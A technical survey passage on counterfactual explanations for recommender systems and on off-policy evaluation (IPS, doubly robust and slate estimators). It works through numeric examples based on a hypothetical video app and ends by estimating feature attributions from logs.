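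One way to explain a recommendation is to find a small set of session items that is both sufficient and necessary. The set is sufficient if the model still recommends the same item when given the set alone, which is called a factual explanation. It is necessary if the model stops recommending the item when the set is removed. Finding the smallest set with both properties is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly.

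Their method, FCESR, therefore trains an agent that goes through the session in order and decides whether to include each item. The agent receives one point if the selected items are sufficient and another if they are necessary. It also receives a smaller bonus that shrinks as the set grows, and another that rises with the recommended item's rank. For a session of five items, the agent might keep the first, fourth and fifth.

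The results depend heavily on the model being explained. With one model on MovieLens, a public set of film ratings, the selected items were sufficient in 92% of cases and necessary in 99.6%. With another model on the same data, they were necessary just as often but sufficient in only 13%. Necessity is easy to achieve, since even randomly chosen items were necessary in 46% to 98% of cases. On a score that combines the two measures, FCESR beat an earlier method in 10 of 15 combinations of model and dataset and lost in the other five. In a test of the reward terms, the explanations contained about half the items in an average session, so they are small mainly because the sessions are short.

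*Reinforced Path Reasoning for Counterfactual Explainable Recommendation* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) changes the recommended item's attributes rather than the user's history. Its agent follows links in a knowledge graph, a network of facts about items, to find a replacement that differs from the recommended item in as few attributes as possible. The explanation names the attributes, such as a film's director, that would have had to differ for the system to recommend the replacement.

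| Method | System it explains in the tests | Role of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual Shapley Values | Agents in games and control tasks | Trained the system |
| PRINCE | Recommender based on random walks | None |
| ACCENT | Neural recommenders | None |
| LXR | Supervised recommenders | None |
| FCESR | Five models that predict the next item in a session | Finds the explanation |
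| Wang and colleagues' method | Model trained to rank items that users liked | Finds the explanation |

No row covers a recommender trained by reinforcement learning. LXR seems the easiest to transfer because it needs only a fixed network that can score edited histories, such as a trained policy or Q-network. ACCENT may transfer less well to a policy that collects its own training data. Without one interaction, the policy might have recommended different items afterwards and so learned from different data. A standard influence function does not account for this.

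Even a successful transfer would explain only what the recommender prefers, and not how long users would have watched.

### What the comparative tests found

In April 2026, Nguyen and colleagues ran the broadest test so far. They reimplemented eleven explanation methods and applied them to six recommenders, none of which was trained by reinforcement learning. Three of the recommenders took a user's history as input, in the form of a list of items, and the other three took the whole network of users and items. The data came from Amazon fashion purchases, MovieLens and Yahoo music ratings. Users had on average about 5 interactions in the Amazon data, about 95 in MovieLens and about 27 in the Yahoo data. The team explained recommendations for 500 randomly chosen users from each dataset.

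For methods that score every past item, the study used the stepwise removal test described earlier and measured how far the scores concentrated on a few items. For methods that name a set of items to remove, it counted how often removing the set pushed the recommendation out of the top three or five, and how many interactions had to be removed. It also recorded running times.

LXR was the most effective of the scoring methods on a standard matrix-factorisation recommender, which represents each user and item by a short list of learned numbers. On the MovieLens data, when the highest-scored films were removed first, the recommended film stayed in the top three at 13% of the steps with LXR, compared with 18% with SHAP. LXR's scores for this data were also the most concentrated. However, the simpler method LIME-RS did much better than LXR on the Amazon data for DiffRec, a recommender that uses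 the kind of diffusion process found in image generators.

Methods that return a set needed longer explanations to succeed. The table gives results for the top three recommendations of the matrix-factorisation recommender.

| Method | Amazon: success | Changes | MovieLens: success | Changes | Yahoo: success | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRINCE | 21% | 0.4 | 14% | 10.3 | 17% | 4.0 |
| ACCENT | 26% | 0.5 | 18% | 1.0 | 27% | 0.9 |
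| LXR | 74% | 1.8 | 81% | 11.2 | 71% | 2.5 |

ACCENT had a low success rate, and the averages and their spread imply that it nearly always proposed either one removal or none. It is designed to let one other item overtake the recommended one, which may only move the recommended item from first place to second. The benchmark counts that as a failure because the item is still in the top three. PRINCE is also designed to change only the top recommendation, so the table shows which method best removes an item from a short list, not which best explains why one item beat another.

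The methods for network-based recommenders scaled much worse. On MovieLens, C2Explainer removed the recommended film from the top three in 98% of cases, but it changed about 222,000 links on average, equal to more than a third of the dataset's interactions. That is too many changes for anyone to read as an explanation. UNR-Explainer averaged only 1.2 changes but succeeded in 19% of cases. GREASE, designed for recommenders, succeeded in 85% of cases on the small Amazon dataset and 19% on MovieLens. Three of the six network methods ran out of memory on the Yahoo data.

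Running times varied just as widely. To explain a single item in a top-five list, a trained LXR network took one or two milliseconds. SHAP took up to 1.3 seconds, and the slowest network method took almost 16 minutes on the Yahoo data. LXR's time excludes training, which the operator would have to repeat when the recommender changes.

*Counterfactual Profile Perturbations for Recommendation Explanations* (Varasteh, McKinnie and Burke, October 2026) casts doubt on how much of LXR's success depends on learning to explain. It compares LXR with a method that just removes the past items most similar to the recommended one. For items drawn from the top ten of a matrix-factorisation recommender, the similarity method did better overall than LXR on all three datasets, though it has the advantage of measuring similarity with the recommender's own learned numbers. With a different recommender, LXR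 was clearly better on the film data but not on the music data.

The explanations were also longer than in Nguyen and colleagues' test, partly because an item had to fall ten places to count. In most conditions, most users needed more than five removals, which the authors expect people to find hard to follow, though they did not test this on users. They also note that some recommendations may have no such explanation, because a very popular item can stay near the top whatever the user's history contains.

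### When the changed history is implausible

A small change to a user's history can still produce a history that a real user is unlikely to have. Černý and colleagues define plausibility as how likely the edited history is according to a model of the training data. Suppose a user gave *Pulp Fiction* four stars and asks why the system recommended *Kill Bill*. An explanation that lowers the rating to three stars is more plausible than one that lowers it to a single star, because a person's rating might vary by a star with their mood.

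More plausible explanations are usually longer. On business reviews from Yelp, the shortest explanations removed 1.65 past interactions on average. This rose to 2.71 with a mild preference for plausible histories, and to 4.16 with a strict minimum for plausibility. For some ways of modelling the data, no valid explanation met the strict minimum.

It is unclear whether users notice the difference a plausibility model makes. Twenty people rated explanations of shop recommendations based on their own card payments. The variant with the highest average score had no plausibility model, but another variant without one scored significantly lower. The top-scoring variant also produced the shortest explanations, with about three shops each, which may be why people liked it.

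The variant that participants preferred had a defect they could not see. It only required the recommended shop's score to fall below a threshold, so the shop could remain a top recommendation if other shops' scores fell too. In the paper's tests on public data, about 30% of explanations made this way left the item among the top recommendations. People may therefore prefer explanations that are sometimes false, so an operator should rerun the recommender on each edited history before showing the explanation.

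Edits to a user's history are harder to interpret for reinforcement-learning recommenders, because the policy helped create that history. Suppose an analyst removes the third video from a session of ten. The policy chose the next seven based partly on the user's reaction to the third, and might have chosen others without it. The edited session could be one the policy would almost never produce. Editing only the most recent video avoids this problem. Rerunning the session in a simulator also avoids it, but the result then depends on the simulator's model of users.

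Preferring plausible states can also mislead users. In the example app, the smallest change to (1,1) is to F alone, which gives (0,1), a state that accounts for 10% of visits. Changing the hour as well gives (0,0), which accounts for 40%. A method that gave enough weight to plausibility would choose the second change and tell the user that a film would have come first if it had been daytime and they had not finished the clip. This is true, but it wrongly suggests that the hour made a difference.

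## Estimating from logs what another policy would have achieved

Running a recommender on an edited history shows what it would have offered, but estimating how long people would have watched requires records of real viewing. Off-policy evaluation uses such records to estimate the return of a target policy, which might be a proposed replacement or the current app without one of its features. Because the records were collected under the logging policy, they mostly describe the items it tended to recommend, and a plain average of them gives the logging policy's return rather than the target policy's.

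Suppose the example app has logged 1,000 decisions in state (1,1). It offered clips 900 times and films 100 times, which led to averages of 10 and 4 minutes of viewing, respectively. The overall average is 9.4 minutes. An engineer is considering a policy that would offer the clip in this state with probability 0.3 and the film with probability 0.7, and wants to know the return if the app used it for one decision and then went back to its usual policy. With one state and two items, the answer is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.8 minutes. A real log has too many states to average each one separately, but a sound estimator should also give 5.8 minutes in this example.

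### Reweighting the records

Inverse propensity scoring (IPS), which has a long history in clinical trials, counts each record in proportion to how much more often the target policy would have made the same choice. Let μ be the logging policy, π the target policy and $G_i$ the return that followed record *i*:

$$\hat V_{\text{IPS}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,G_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}{\mu(a_i\mid s_i)}$$

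A clip gets a weight of 0.3/0.9 = 1/3 and a film gets 0.7/0.1 = 7. The estimate is (900 × 1/3 × 10 + 100 × 7 × 4)/1,000 = 5.8 minutes.

IPS is unbiased, meaning right on average over many possible logs, if three conditions hold. The logging policy must sometimes show every item the target policy might show (the support condition). The logged propensities must be correct. The recorded state must include everything that influenced both the choice of item and the viewing that followed. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Slate Recommendations with Sequential Reward Interactions* (McInerney, Brost and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a music service that mostly recommends pop to younger listeners, who may be more active whatever they hear. Pop then looks better in the log than it is, and weighting corrects this only if the recorded state includes age.

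The price is variance. Each film record counts 21 times as much as each clip record, so the estimate depends heavily on 100 visits. The effective sample size expresses this as a number of equally weighted records:

$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{1{,}000^2}{900\times\frac19+100\times 49}=200$$

The log of 1,000 decisions is worth roughly 200 decisions made by the target policy itself.

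Self-normalised IPS divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records:

$$\hat V_{\text{SN}}=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,G_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

In the example, both formulas give 5.8 minutes because the weights average exactly 1. By chance, the log could instead contain 110 films and 890 clips. The weights would then average 1.07, and IPS would give 6.05 minutes while the self-normalised form would give 5.67. If every visit in that log had lasted exactly 10 minutes, IPS would give 10.7 and the self-normalised form would give the correct 10. *Off-policy evaluation for slate recommendation* (Swaminathan, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2016) notes that the self-normalised form generally has lower variance, but also a bias that disappears as the log grows.

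Another common remedy is to cap large weights, which adds a bias that more data will not remove. If the engineer caps the weights at 3 and then normalises, the estimate moves from 5.8 to 7.0 minutes because the films now get too little weight. The effective sample size rises from 200 to 360, so the estimate appears more reliable.

### Modelling the return instead

The direct method doesn't use weights. An analyst trains a model $\hat q(s,a)$ to predict the return after each item, then averages its predictions over the target policy's choices:

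$$\hat V_{\text{DM}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_a\pi(a\mid s_i)\,\hat q(s_i,a)$$

This usually has much lower variance than IPS, but any systematic error in the model biases the estimate. Suppose the model leaves out F and learns a single average for each item from the app's whole log. The app mostly offers films to users who didn't finish the last clip, and those users watch for longer after a film. The model therefore predicts 7.6 minutes after a film and 9.6 after a clip, and the direct method gives 8.2 minutes for state (1,1). A longer log would reduce the variance of this estimate but wouldn't correct the error.

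The doubly robust estimator starts from the model's answer and uses the weighted records to correct it:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\sum_a\pi(a\mid s_i)\,\hat q(s_i,a)+w_i\big(G_i-\hat q(s_i,a_i)\big)\Big]$$

In state (1,1), the model without F predicts 0.4 minutes too few for clips and 3.6 too many for films. The correction is (900 × 1/3 × 0.4 − 100 × 7 × 3.6)/1,000 = −2.4 minutes, which brings the estimate from 8.2 back to 5.8.

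The estimator is "doubly" robust because it is right on average if either the model or the propensities are right. If the app had wrongly recorded the clip's propensity as 0.8, IPS would give 4.8 minutes, but the doubly robust estimator with an accurate model would still give 5.8. With both the wrong propensities and the model that leaves out F, it would give 7.1. *CASP* (Chapagain, 2026), a method for choosing between recommendation policies offline, also scores each record with a model that was not trained on that record, so that a model that has memorised its training data doesn't appear more accurate than it is.

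The table compares the precision of these methods for the example log, assuming that viewing times after either item have a standard deviation of 5 minutes.

| Method | Estimate, minutes | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| IPS | 5.8 | ±0.83 |
| Self-normalised IPS | 5.8 | ±0.74 |
| Doubly robust, accurate model | 5.8 | ±0.69 |
| Doubly robust, model without F | 5.8 | ±0.84 |
| Live test of the target policy on 1,000 visits | 5.8 | ±0.35 |

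With the poor model, the doubly robust estimator is no more precise than IPS, because the model's error for films is almost as large as the return itself. The correction removes the bias, but the variance falls only if the model is good.

### Choices missing from the log

If the app had never shown films in state (1,1), no method could recover their 4 minutes. The log would contain 1,000 clips, each with a propensity of 1 and a weight of 0.3. IPS would give 3 minutes, in effect counting each film as 0 minutes. Self-normalised IPS would give 10 minutes, as if films and clips earned the same watch time. The direct method would rely on the model's extrapolation from films shown in other states, and the doubly robust estimator would have no film records to correct it. Swaminathan and colleagues note that unbiased off-policy evaluation is impossible without support.

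This is why a log from a deterministic recommender, such as the one in the Pinterest test, is of so little use for evaluating other policies. A common solution is to show a random item in a small fraction of cases and log the resulting probabilities. If the fraction is very small, the support condition holds but the estimate may still be too noisy to be of much use. If the example app had shown films in 1% of visits to (1,1) instead of 10%, each film would have a weight of 70, and the 1,000 decisions would carry about as much information as 20 made by the policy being evaluated.

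### Long sessions

The estimate of 5.8 minutes assumes that the app returns to its usual policy after one decision. To estimate the effect of following the target policy throughout, an analyst would have to treat each session as one record and weight it by the product of the ratios for all its decisions. If a session had ten decisions, each with the same probabilities as in state (1,1), a session of ten films would get a weight of $7^{10}$, about 282 million.

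The logging policy would produce such a session only once in ten billion. Sessions with eight or more films would make up 38% of all sessions under the target policy, but a log of a million sessions would probably contain none. For one decision, the average squared weight is 5, so 1,000 records have an effective sample size of 200. For ten decisions, it is $5^{10}$, or about 9.8 million, so ten million logged sessions have an effective sample size of about one.

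Per-decision weighting reduces the problem by weighting each reward only for the choices made up to that point:

$$\hat V_{\text{PD}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t}\gamma^{\,t-1}\Big(\prod_{k=1}^{t}w_{i,k}\Big)r_{i,t}$$

With per-decision weighting, a million sessions are worth 200,000 for estimating the first reward, 8,000 for the third, and still only a tenth of a session for the tenth. The method therefore helps most when the discount factor is low. With Pinterest's γ of 0.75, the tenth reward counts 8% as much as the first, compared with 39% at 0.9. Per-decision weighting also assumes that later choices can't affect earlier rewards. This is nearly always safe, although it could fail if the app showed users a list of what was coming next.

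Marginalised weighting replaces the product with a ratio of how often each policy reaches a state at a given step:

$$\frac{d_t^{\pi}(s)}{d_t^{\mu}(s)}\cdot\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\mu(a\mid s)}$$

Here $d_t^{\pi}(s)$ is the share of sessions in state *s* at step *t* under the target policy, and $d_t^{\mu}(s)$ is the same share under the logging policy. If the target policy would reach (1,1) at the tenth step half as often as the logging policy does, a film offered there has a weight of 0.5 × 7 = 3.5, whatever the app offered before. This method works only if the state includes everything about the past that affects later viewing. If users got bored after five films and the state recorded only the last item, the weights would not account for the boredom. The analyst must also estimate the target policy's state shares from the same log, which adds error.

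*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that evaluators of recommenders usually treat each recommendation as a separate decision. This avoids multiplying importance weights across steps, but it ignores how a recommendation affects later states.

### Slates

A slate causes the same difficulty within a single decision. There are about nine billion ways to fill five ordered places from 100 candidate films, so the target policy will rarely choose a slate that appears in the log. Swaminathan and colleagues address this with the pseudoinverse estimator. They assume that a slate's expected reward is a sum of contributions, one from each place. A contribution may depend on the state, the item and its position, but not on the other items in the slate. If the logging policy fills each of the ℓ places independently, the weight becomes

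$$\sum_{j=1}^{\ell}\frac{\pi(a_j\mid s)}{\mu(a_j\mid s)}-\ell+1$$

The estimator adds the ratios instead of multiplying them. Each ratio corrects the contribution of one place and leaves the others at their logged level, and the last two terms remove the repeated counting that the addition causes. When the logging policy doesn't fill the places independently, the estimator uses a matrix operation called a pseudoinverse.

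In the example, each of the slate's five places has a ratio of 1/3 or 7. If all five ratios are 7, the slate's weight is 16,807 with the product and 31 with the sum formula. A log of 100,000 slates has an effective sample size of 32 with products and about 4,800 with sums. However, the sum formula can give negative weights. A slate in which all five ratios are 1/3 has a weight of −2.3, so a small log could produce a negative estimate of viewing time.

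*Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation for Slate Recommendations* (Chaudhari, Arbour and colleagues, 2023) uses the same sum to estimate the whole distribution of rewards, so that an operator can look at the worst outcomes as well as the average. This requires the stronger assumption that the probability of a reward below any given level is itself a sum over places. In a simulator built from film ratings, the paper's estimates of the mean and median had much lower error than estimates based on products, even though the assumption did not hold exactly. The paper also shows how to allow for interactions between pairs of places by adding up products of two ratios, which relaxes the assumption but brings back some of the variance.

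The additive assumption is unrealistic for a playlist, where listeners' reactions carry over from one track to the next. In data from a large music service, McInerney and colleagues found that listeners skipped 41% of tracks overall, but 78% of those that followed a skip and only 21% of the others. Their estimator, reward interaction IPS, assumes that the reaction to a track depends on the state, the track, its position and the reaction to the previous track. The estimator needs a separate reward for every position. Its weights accumulate down the playlist, and it rescales them at each position so that they average 1. To keep the effective sample size from falling below a chosen threshold, it ignores the earliest choices when necessary, but this adds some bias.

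Both approaches may fail for the stacked, swipeable rows on the home pages of streaming services. *From Click Modeling to Offline and Off-Policy Evaluation in Carousel Recommendation* (Kang, 2026) reports an eye-tracking study in which 87 people chose films from such rows. The data contradicted four common assumptions about how people browse. For example, people usually looked at the films before the row's title, and often never looked at the title. A film's position also affected clicks, even among films people had looked at. Kang describes off-policy evaluation for these layouts as an open gap.

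### Large catalogues

Even when a recommender shows one item at a time, most videos in a catalogue of a million have few or no records in any given state. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (Aouali, 2026) explains that this harms both main approaches. Reward models have to extrapolate to items with little data, which adds bias, and propensities become so small that IPS has very high variance.

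One solution is to compute weights for groups of items. Suppose the logging policy shows a particular comedy with probability 0.0001 and the target policy shows it with probability 0.01. That comedy's weight is 100, but if the logging policy shows comedies 20% of the time and the target policy 30%, the group's weight is 1.5. The analyst can also evaluate a comedy that the app never showed by using data from other comedies.

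The estimate is unbiased if all items in a group would bring the same return in a given state, or if the target policy changes how often the app shows comedies without changing its choice among them. If neither condition holds, the estimate can be badly wrong. For example, a policy that kept comedies at 20% but replaced good ones with bad ones would appear to make no difference.

Item embeddings can play the same role as groups. The weight is the ratio of the two policies' probabilities of showing an item with that embedding. This assumes that the embedding captures everything about the item that affects the return. Kiyohara, Nomura and Saito (2024), in *Off-Policy Evaluation of Slate Bandit Policies via Optimizing Abstraction*, learn the groups from the log and apply them to whole slates. They argue that groups that satisfy the assumption exactly are not always the best choice. In a hypothetical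 example, exact groups have no bias and a variance of 1.0, so their mean squared error is 1.0. Coarser groups with a bias of 0.5 and a variance of 0.2 have a lower error of 0.5² + 0.2 = 0.45.

Aouali instead proposes a reward model in which items share hidden factors, so records about one item also help predict rewards for similar ones. The model can be used even if the logging policy never showed some items, as long as the shared factors describe the catalogue well. All of these methods make up for missing records by assuming that certain items are alike.

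Many large recommenders also choose items in two stages. A candidate generator picks a few hundred items from the catalogue, and a ranker then chooses among them. Chapagain points out that changing the generator changes which items the ranker can show, so the weight has to include both stages. If the target policy uses a generator five times as often as the logging policy, and its ranker picks an item from that generator's list three times as often, the item's weight is 5 × 3 = 15.

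CASP scores each policy by its doubly robust estimate minus a penalty for relying on weak support. The penalty is proportional to the average squared weight, which is 5 for the target policy in the example. In simulations and a test built from film ratings, CASP chose better-supported policies when ranking by support and ranking by estimated value gave different results. It did not always choose the policy with the highest value, and Chapagain doesn't claim that it should.

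### Why the usual offline test falls short

Most offline tests of reinforcement-learning recommenders don't estimate what another policy would have achieved. *Taming the Dynamics of Recommender Systems* (Deffayet, 2024) includes a coauthored survey of papers from major conferences between 2017 and October 2022. Of the 39 papers on recommending items in sequence, 24 used an offline test, and 22 of those used next-item prediction. This test hides the next item a user interacted with and checks whether the recommender ranks it near the top.

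*Deep Reinforcement Learning based Recommendation with Explicit User-Item Interactions Modeling* (2018) uses a related test. The recommender chooses from the items in the user's logged session, because only those have recorded feedback. The test therefore measures how well the recommender reorders the logged items, and it can't give credit for recommending an item the user hadn't already seen.

Deffayet objects that next-item prediction gives credit for one correct guess at a time, leaves out the total reward over a session, and counts the logged choice as the right answer. Suppose an older version of the example app had offered clips 90% of the time to users with F = 0, and users had watched whatever they were offered. A policy that always offered clips would score 90% and one that always offered films 10%, even though films bring those users two more minutes.

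The last objection is that the test doesn't show whether a recommender's top few items, the only ones users see, are safe to show. A recommender could rank a terrible item first and the logged item second, and still score well. Value estimates contain errors, and the top-ranked item is more likely than others to have an estimate that is too high. Reinforcement learning can make this worse because it updates the estimate for one state using the estimate for the next, which spreads errors.

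Off-policy evaluation avoids these problems in principle, but Deffayet notes a further problem besides variance. If engineers use the same propensity weights to train and evaluate a policy, the errors in training and evaluation are likely to match. In the extreme case, the policy appears optimal whatever its true performance. Deffayet concludes that there is not yet a fully satisfactory way to evaluate such policies offline.

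### Agreement with live tests

McInerney and colleagues compared three estimators against a live test in the summer of 2019 that randomly assigned about four million listeners to four ways of shuffling playlists. They used data from one shuffle to estimate how many of the first ten tracks listeners would not skip under each of the four. With data from the purely random shuffle, the root mean squared error was 1.893 for IPS on whole playlists, 0.263 for a method that treats each position independently, and 0.194 for reward interaction IPS.

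Those figures support the new estimator over the older ones, but every estimator was less accurate than simply assuming that all the shuffles would do as well as the random one. In the live test, the four shuffles averaged 5.86, 5.90, 6.00 and 6.09 unskipped tracks, a range of only 0.23. The assumption of no difference would have been off by about 0.14 tracks, less than any of the estimators. For listening time, it would have been off by about 20 seconds, compared with 43 seconds for the best estimator. The estimators might do better on policies that differ more, but this test doesn't show that they could have picked the best shuffle.

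More data reduced the errors of IPS and reward interaction IPS but hardly improved the method that assumes independent positions. As the log grows, that method's estimates vary less but stay biased.

This comparison is now seven years old, and several newer methods have weaker evidence on this point. Kiyohara and colleagues tested theirs on classification datasets converted into simulated recommendation logs, and Chapagain used simulations and reconstructed film data. The researchers know the true answer in both cases, so they can measure error precisely. But real users, unlike simulated ones, don't follow the researchers' rules and may break the assumptions that an estimator needs.

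Wilm and Normann (2025), in *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, provide more recent live evidence, although they studied simpler offline measures rather than off-policy estimators. They trained one model for the German online shop OTTO with an adjustable balance between clicks and orders. For two weeks in 2024, they served five settings of this balance to five random groups of users, with 26.5 million impressions in total. One offline measure was the share of test clicks for which the clicked item was in the model's top 20. A setting that scored 1% higher on this measure had a click-through rate about 0.9% higher, but the rate at which clicks led to orders was about 0.2% lower. The extra clicks more than made up for this, so the settings that favoured clicks sold more units.

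A measure based on next-item prediction can therefore track live clicks, at least across five versions of one model. This doesn't contradict Deffayet, whose objection is about rewards over a whole session and policies that depart from the logged choices. *On the Value of Bandit Feedback for Offline Recommender System Evaluation* (2019) also reported that traditional offline test results often correlate poorly with live performance. The lower rate of orders per click shows that an offline measure can predict one live result well and get the direction of another wrong.

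Jeunen (2026), in *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation*, uses off-policy estimators to analyze a live A/B test rather than replace it. An A/B test normally assigns some users to one policy and the rest to another, then subtracts one group's average outcome from the other's. Jeunen treats the test as a single log from a mixture of the two policies. Each record is weighted by the difference between the two policies' probabilities of choosing the logged action, divided by the mixture's probability of choosing it.

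Suppose the example app split visits to (1,1) equally between the current policy and the proposed one. The mixture would offer clips with probability 0.6 and films with probability 0.4. A clip would have a weight of (0.3 − 0.9)/0.6 = −1 and a film a weight of (0.7 − 0.1)/0.4 = 1.5. The estimated difference is 0.6 × (−1) × 10 + 0.4 × 1.5 × 4 = −3.6 minutes, which matches 5.8 − 9.4. In the usual analysis, every record has a weight of 2 or −2. Using the mixture's probabilities instead lowers the average squared weight from 4 to 1.5, which generally narrows the interval from the same test.

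The gain comes from items that both policies might offer. If the policies are equally likely to offer an item, its weight is zero, because the user's reaction can't show which policy is better. Jeunen proves that the variance can't be higher than in the usual analysis once the estimator subtracts a suitable baseline from the rewards, and confirms the gain in simulations. However, the proof assumes that the reward depends only on the state and the item. If the reward is a long-run return, two users who see the same item now may see different ones later because they are in different groups. Their returns can then differ because of the policies, and ignoring those returns would bias the result.

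### What to check before trusting an estimate

An analyst can check support before looking at any rewards. For each logged state, the analyst adds up the target policy's probabilities of showing items that the logging policy would never show. If the example app had never offered films in (1,1), this total would be 0.7 in that state. Chapagain recommends reporting the total with the estimate. If it is small, the analyst can limit the target policy to supported items and evaluate that version, as long as they explain in the report that this is a slightly different policy.

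The logged propensities also need checking. Among decisions where the log gives the clip a probability of 0.9, about 90% should be clips. The weights should also average close to 1 over the whole log. In the case where the app recorded 0.8 instead of 0.9, they average 0.69, which would reveal the error. An average near 1 does not guarantee that the propensities are correct, because errors in different states can cancel out. Where the propensities come from a model, as in the music study by Matveev and colleagues, the estimate is worth repeating with a different model. More records will not correct a bias in the reconstructed probabilities.

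The distribution of the weights shows how many records the estimate effectively depends on. An analyst should check the largest weight and the share of the total that comes from the few heaviest records, as well as the effective sample size. A high effective sample size can mislead, as it did when the engineer capped the weights. McInerney and colleagues describe another case, in which sequences are so long that nearly every record contains an extreme ratio. The normalised weights then become similar again and the effective sample size rises, although every record is equally bad. The weights of long sessions may also look harmless because the sessions that would have had enormous weights never occurred. In that case, the average weight is well below 1.

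A confidence interval should treat users or whole sessions as the independent units, because decisions by the same person tend to be alike. One way to compute it is to resample users at random many times and recalculate the estimate each time. The interval then reflects chance variation in the log, but not errors in the reward model, the propensities or the assumptions about slates and groups. The direct method's estimate of 8.2 minutes could therefore have a very narrow interval and still be wrong. If engineers compare many policies and pick the one with the highest estimate, that estimate is probably too high. They should recalculate it on part of the log that they used neither to train nor to choose the policy.

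The precision an estimate needs depends on the decision. In the example, IPS gives an interval of about 5.0 to 6.6 minutes, far below the current 9.4, so the engineer can reject the proposed policy without a live test. The engineer could not use the same log to determine whether a policy with similar weights was better than the current one by half a minute.

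## Measuring what a feature is worth by evaluating the policy without it

Computing an outcome attribution requires the returns a recommender would get if it used only some of its features. Off-policy evaluation can estimate these returns from a log, without using a simulator or removing features from the live app.

### Joining the two methods

In a state that can't recur within a session, the partial-information policy $\pi_S$ makes one decision and the normal policy makes all the others. The log already shows what happens when the normal policy makes them, so only the one decision needs a weight:

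$$w_S(a)=\frac{\pi_S(a\mid s)}{\pi(a\mid s)}$$

This holds if the log comes from the policy the analyst wants to explain. The returns in an older policy's log would also reflect that policy's later choices, which would need weights too.

$\pi_S$ averages over many states, so it can give a positive probability to an item the app can't offer in the current state, such as a film that isn't licensed in the user's country. Beechey and colleagues set such probabilities to zero and rescale the rest.

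All of this follows from the definitions, but it is not an established procedure. Beechey and Şimşek come close with the version of their outcome network that learns action values from stored data and weights them by $\pi_S$. In off-policy evaluation terms, this is a direct method because it relies on a model of the return and does not use propensities. They tested it on a small version of Mastermind, and it is unclear whether anyone has tried it on a recommender.

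### The calculation on 1,000 decisions

All four values come from the 900 clip records and 100 film records for state (1,1). The margins of error are for the doubly robust estimator with an accurate model, again with an assumed standard deviation of 5 minutes.

| Known features | Probability of clip | Weight of a clip | Weight of a film | Estimated minutes | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
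| Neither | 0.5 | 0.56 | 5 | 7 ± 0.52 | 360 |
| E only | 0.74 | 0.82 | 2.6 | 8.44 ± 0.35 | 779 |
| F only | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 9.4 ± 0.31 | 1,000 |
| Both | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 9.4 ± 0.31 | 1,000 |

The Shapley formula turns these values into credits:

$$\phi_F=\tfrac12(9.4-7)+\tfrac12(9.4-8.44)=1.68$$

$$\phi_E=\tfrac12(8.44-7)+\tfrac12(9.4-9.4)=0.72$$

The margins are ±0.29 minutes for F and ±0.12 for E. Combining the margins in the table as if they came from four separate logs would give ±0.38 for each credit, which is too wide because the four estimates share records and much of their error cancels when one is subtracted from another.

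Even a narrow margin of error around E's credit doesn't show that the app uses the hour, because the hour gets its 0.72 minutes only as a substitute for F.

There is a shorter route to the same credits. The outcome function is a weighted sum of action values, so by linearity a feature's outcome credit is the sum, over items, of its behaviour credit times the item's action value. F's behaviour credit is +0.28 for the clip and −0.28 for the film, which gives 0.28 × 10 − 0.28 × 4 = 1.68 minutes. With a log of *n* records, the estimate is

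$$\hat\phi_i=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{\phi_i^{\text{beh}}(s_j,a_j)}{\pi(a_j\mid s_j)}\,G_j$$

An operator who already computes behaviour attributions can therefore estimate outcome attributions without evaluating every subset of features separately. The operator divides each logged item's behaviour credit by the item's propensity, multiplies by the return, and averages the results.

In the formula, both credits are multiples of the clip's lead over the film, estimated from the log as 6 minutes, give or take 1. An error in the lead therefore changes both credits in the same proportion, and F keeps 70% of the total. With three or more items, errors in the action values could also change the split. The behaviour credits have some additional error because they depend on how often each state appears in the log.

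A direct method can give badly wrong values here. The return model that left out F predicted 9.6 minutes after a clip and 7.6 after a film, a lead of only 2 minutes. Using that model, the method would credit F with 0.56 minutes and E with 0.24, a third of the right amounts.

### When the log has too little to say

The more strongly a feature determines the choice, the harder it is to estimate the feature's worth from the log. Suppose the app offered the preferred item 99% of the time instead of 90%. Each film in (1,1) would have a weight of 50 in the estimate without either feature, and 1,000 decisions would have an effective sample size of about 40. If the app always offered the preferred item, the support condition would fail, because the policy without F would still offer a film in a fifth of visits.

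A large catalogue makes this worse. When no features are known, $\pi_S$ spreads its probability over everything the app recommends to anyone, and a given user has seen very little of that. An analyst could instead attribute the return from choosing among a few plausible items, provided they state that the attribution covers only that choice.

A real state may also occur only once, which is too little data to estimate the credits for that state, but the formula above can average the credits over a whole log. In the example app, the averages over all visited states are 1.31 minutes for F and 0.29 for E. They add up to 1.6, the difference between the current 8.6 minutes and the 7 that the app would get with neither feature.

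These numbers measure what a feature is worth to the existing policy. If the app had to infer F from the hour for one decision, the average return would fall from 8.6 minutes to 7.58. But a better rule based on the hour alone, offering clips in the evening and films at other times, has an average return of 8.2 minutes. Beechey and colleagues avoid retraining because a newly trained policy solves a different problem and may not resemble the one they want to explain. That is a good reason when the purpose is explanation, but an engineer deciding whether to keep collecting F should evaluate the retrained policy.

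### States that recur and features withheld for a whole session

Under the outcome definition, the policy lacks the withheld information at every visit to the state, so if a session can return to (1,1), the analyst has to multiply the weights for all its visits there. Decisions elsewhere keep a weight of 1. If every session passed through (1,1) three times, a session with a film at each visit would have a weight of 125 in the estimate without either feature, and 1,000 sessions would have an effective sample size of about 47. Without F alone, the effective sample size would be about 472.

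Weighting only one visit would keep the variance down, but it would measure the effect of removing the feature on that visit alone. In the grid where missing coordinates cut the agent's return from 6 to 0, missing them on just the first visit would have cut it only to about 5.1.

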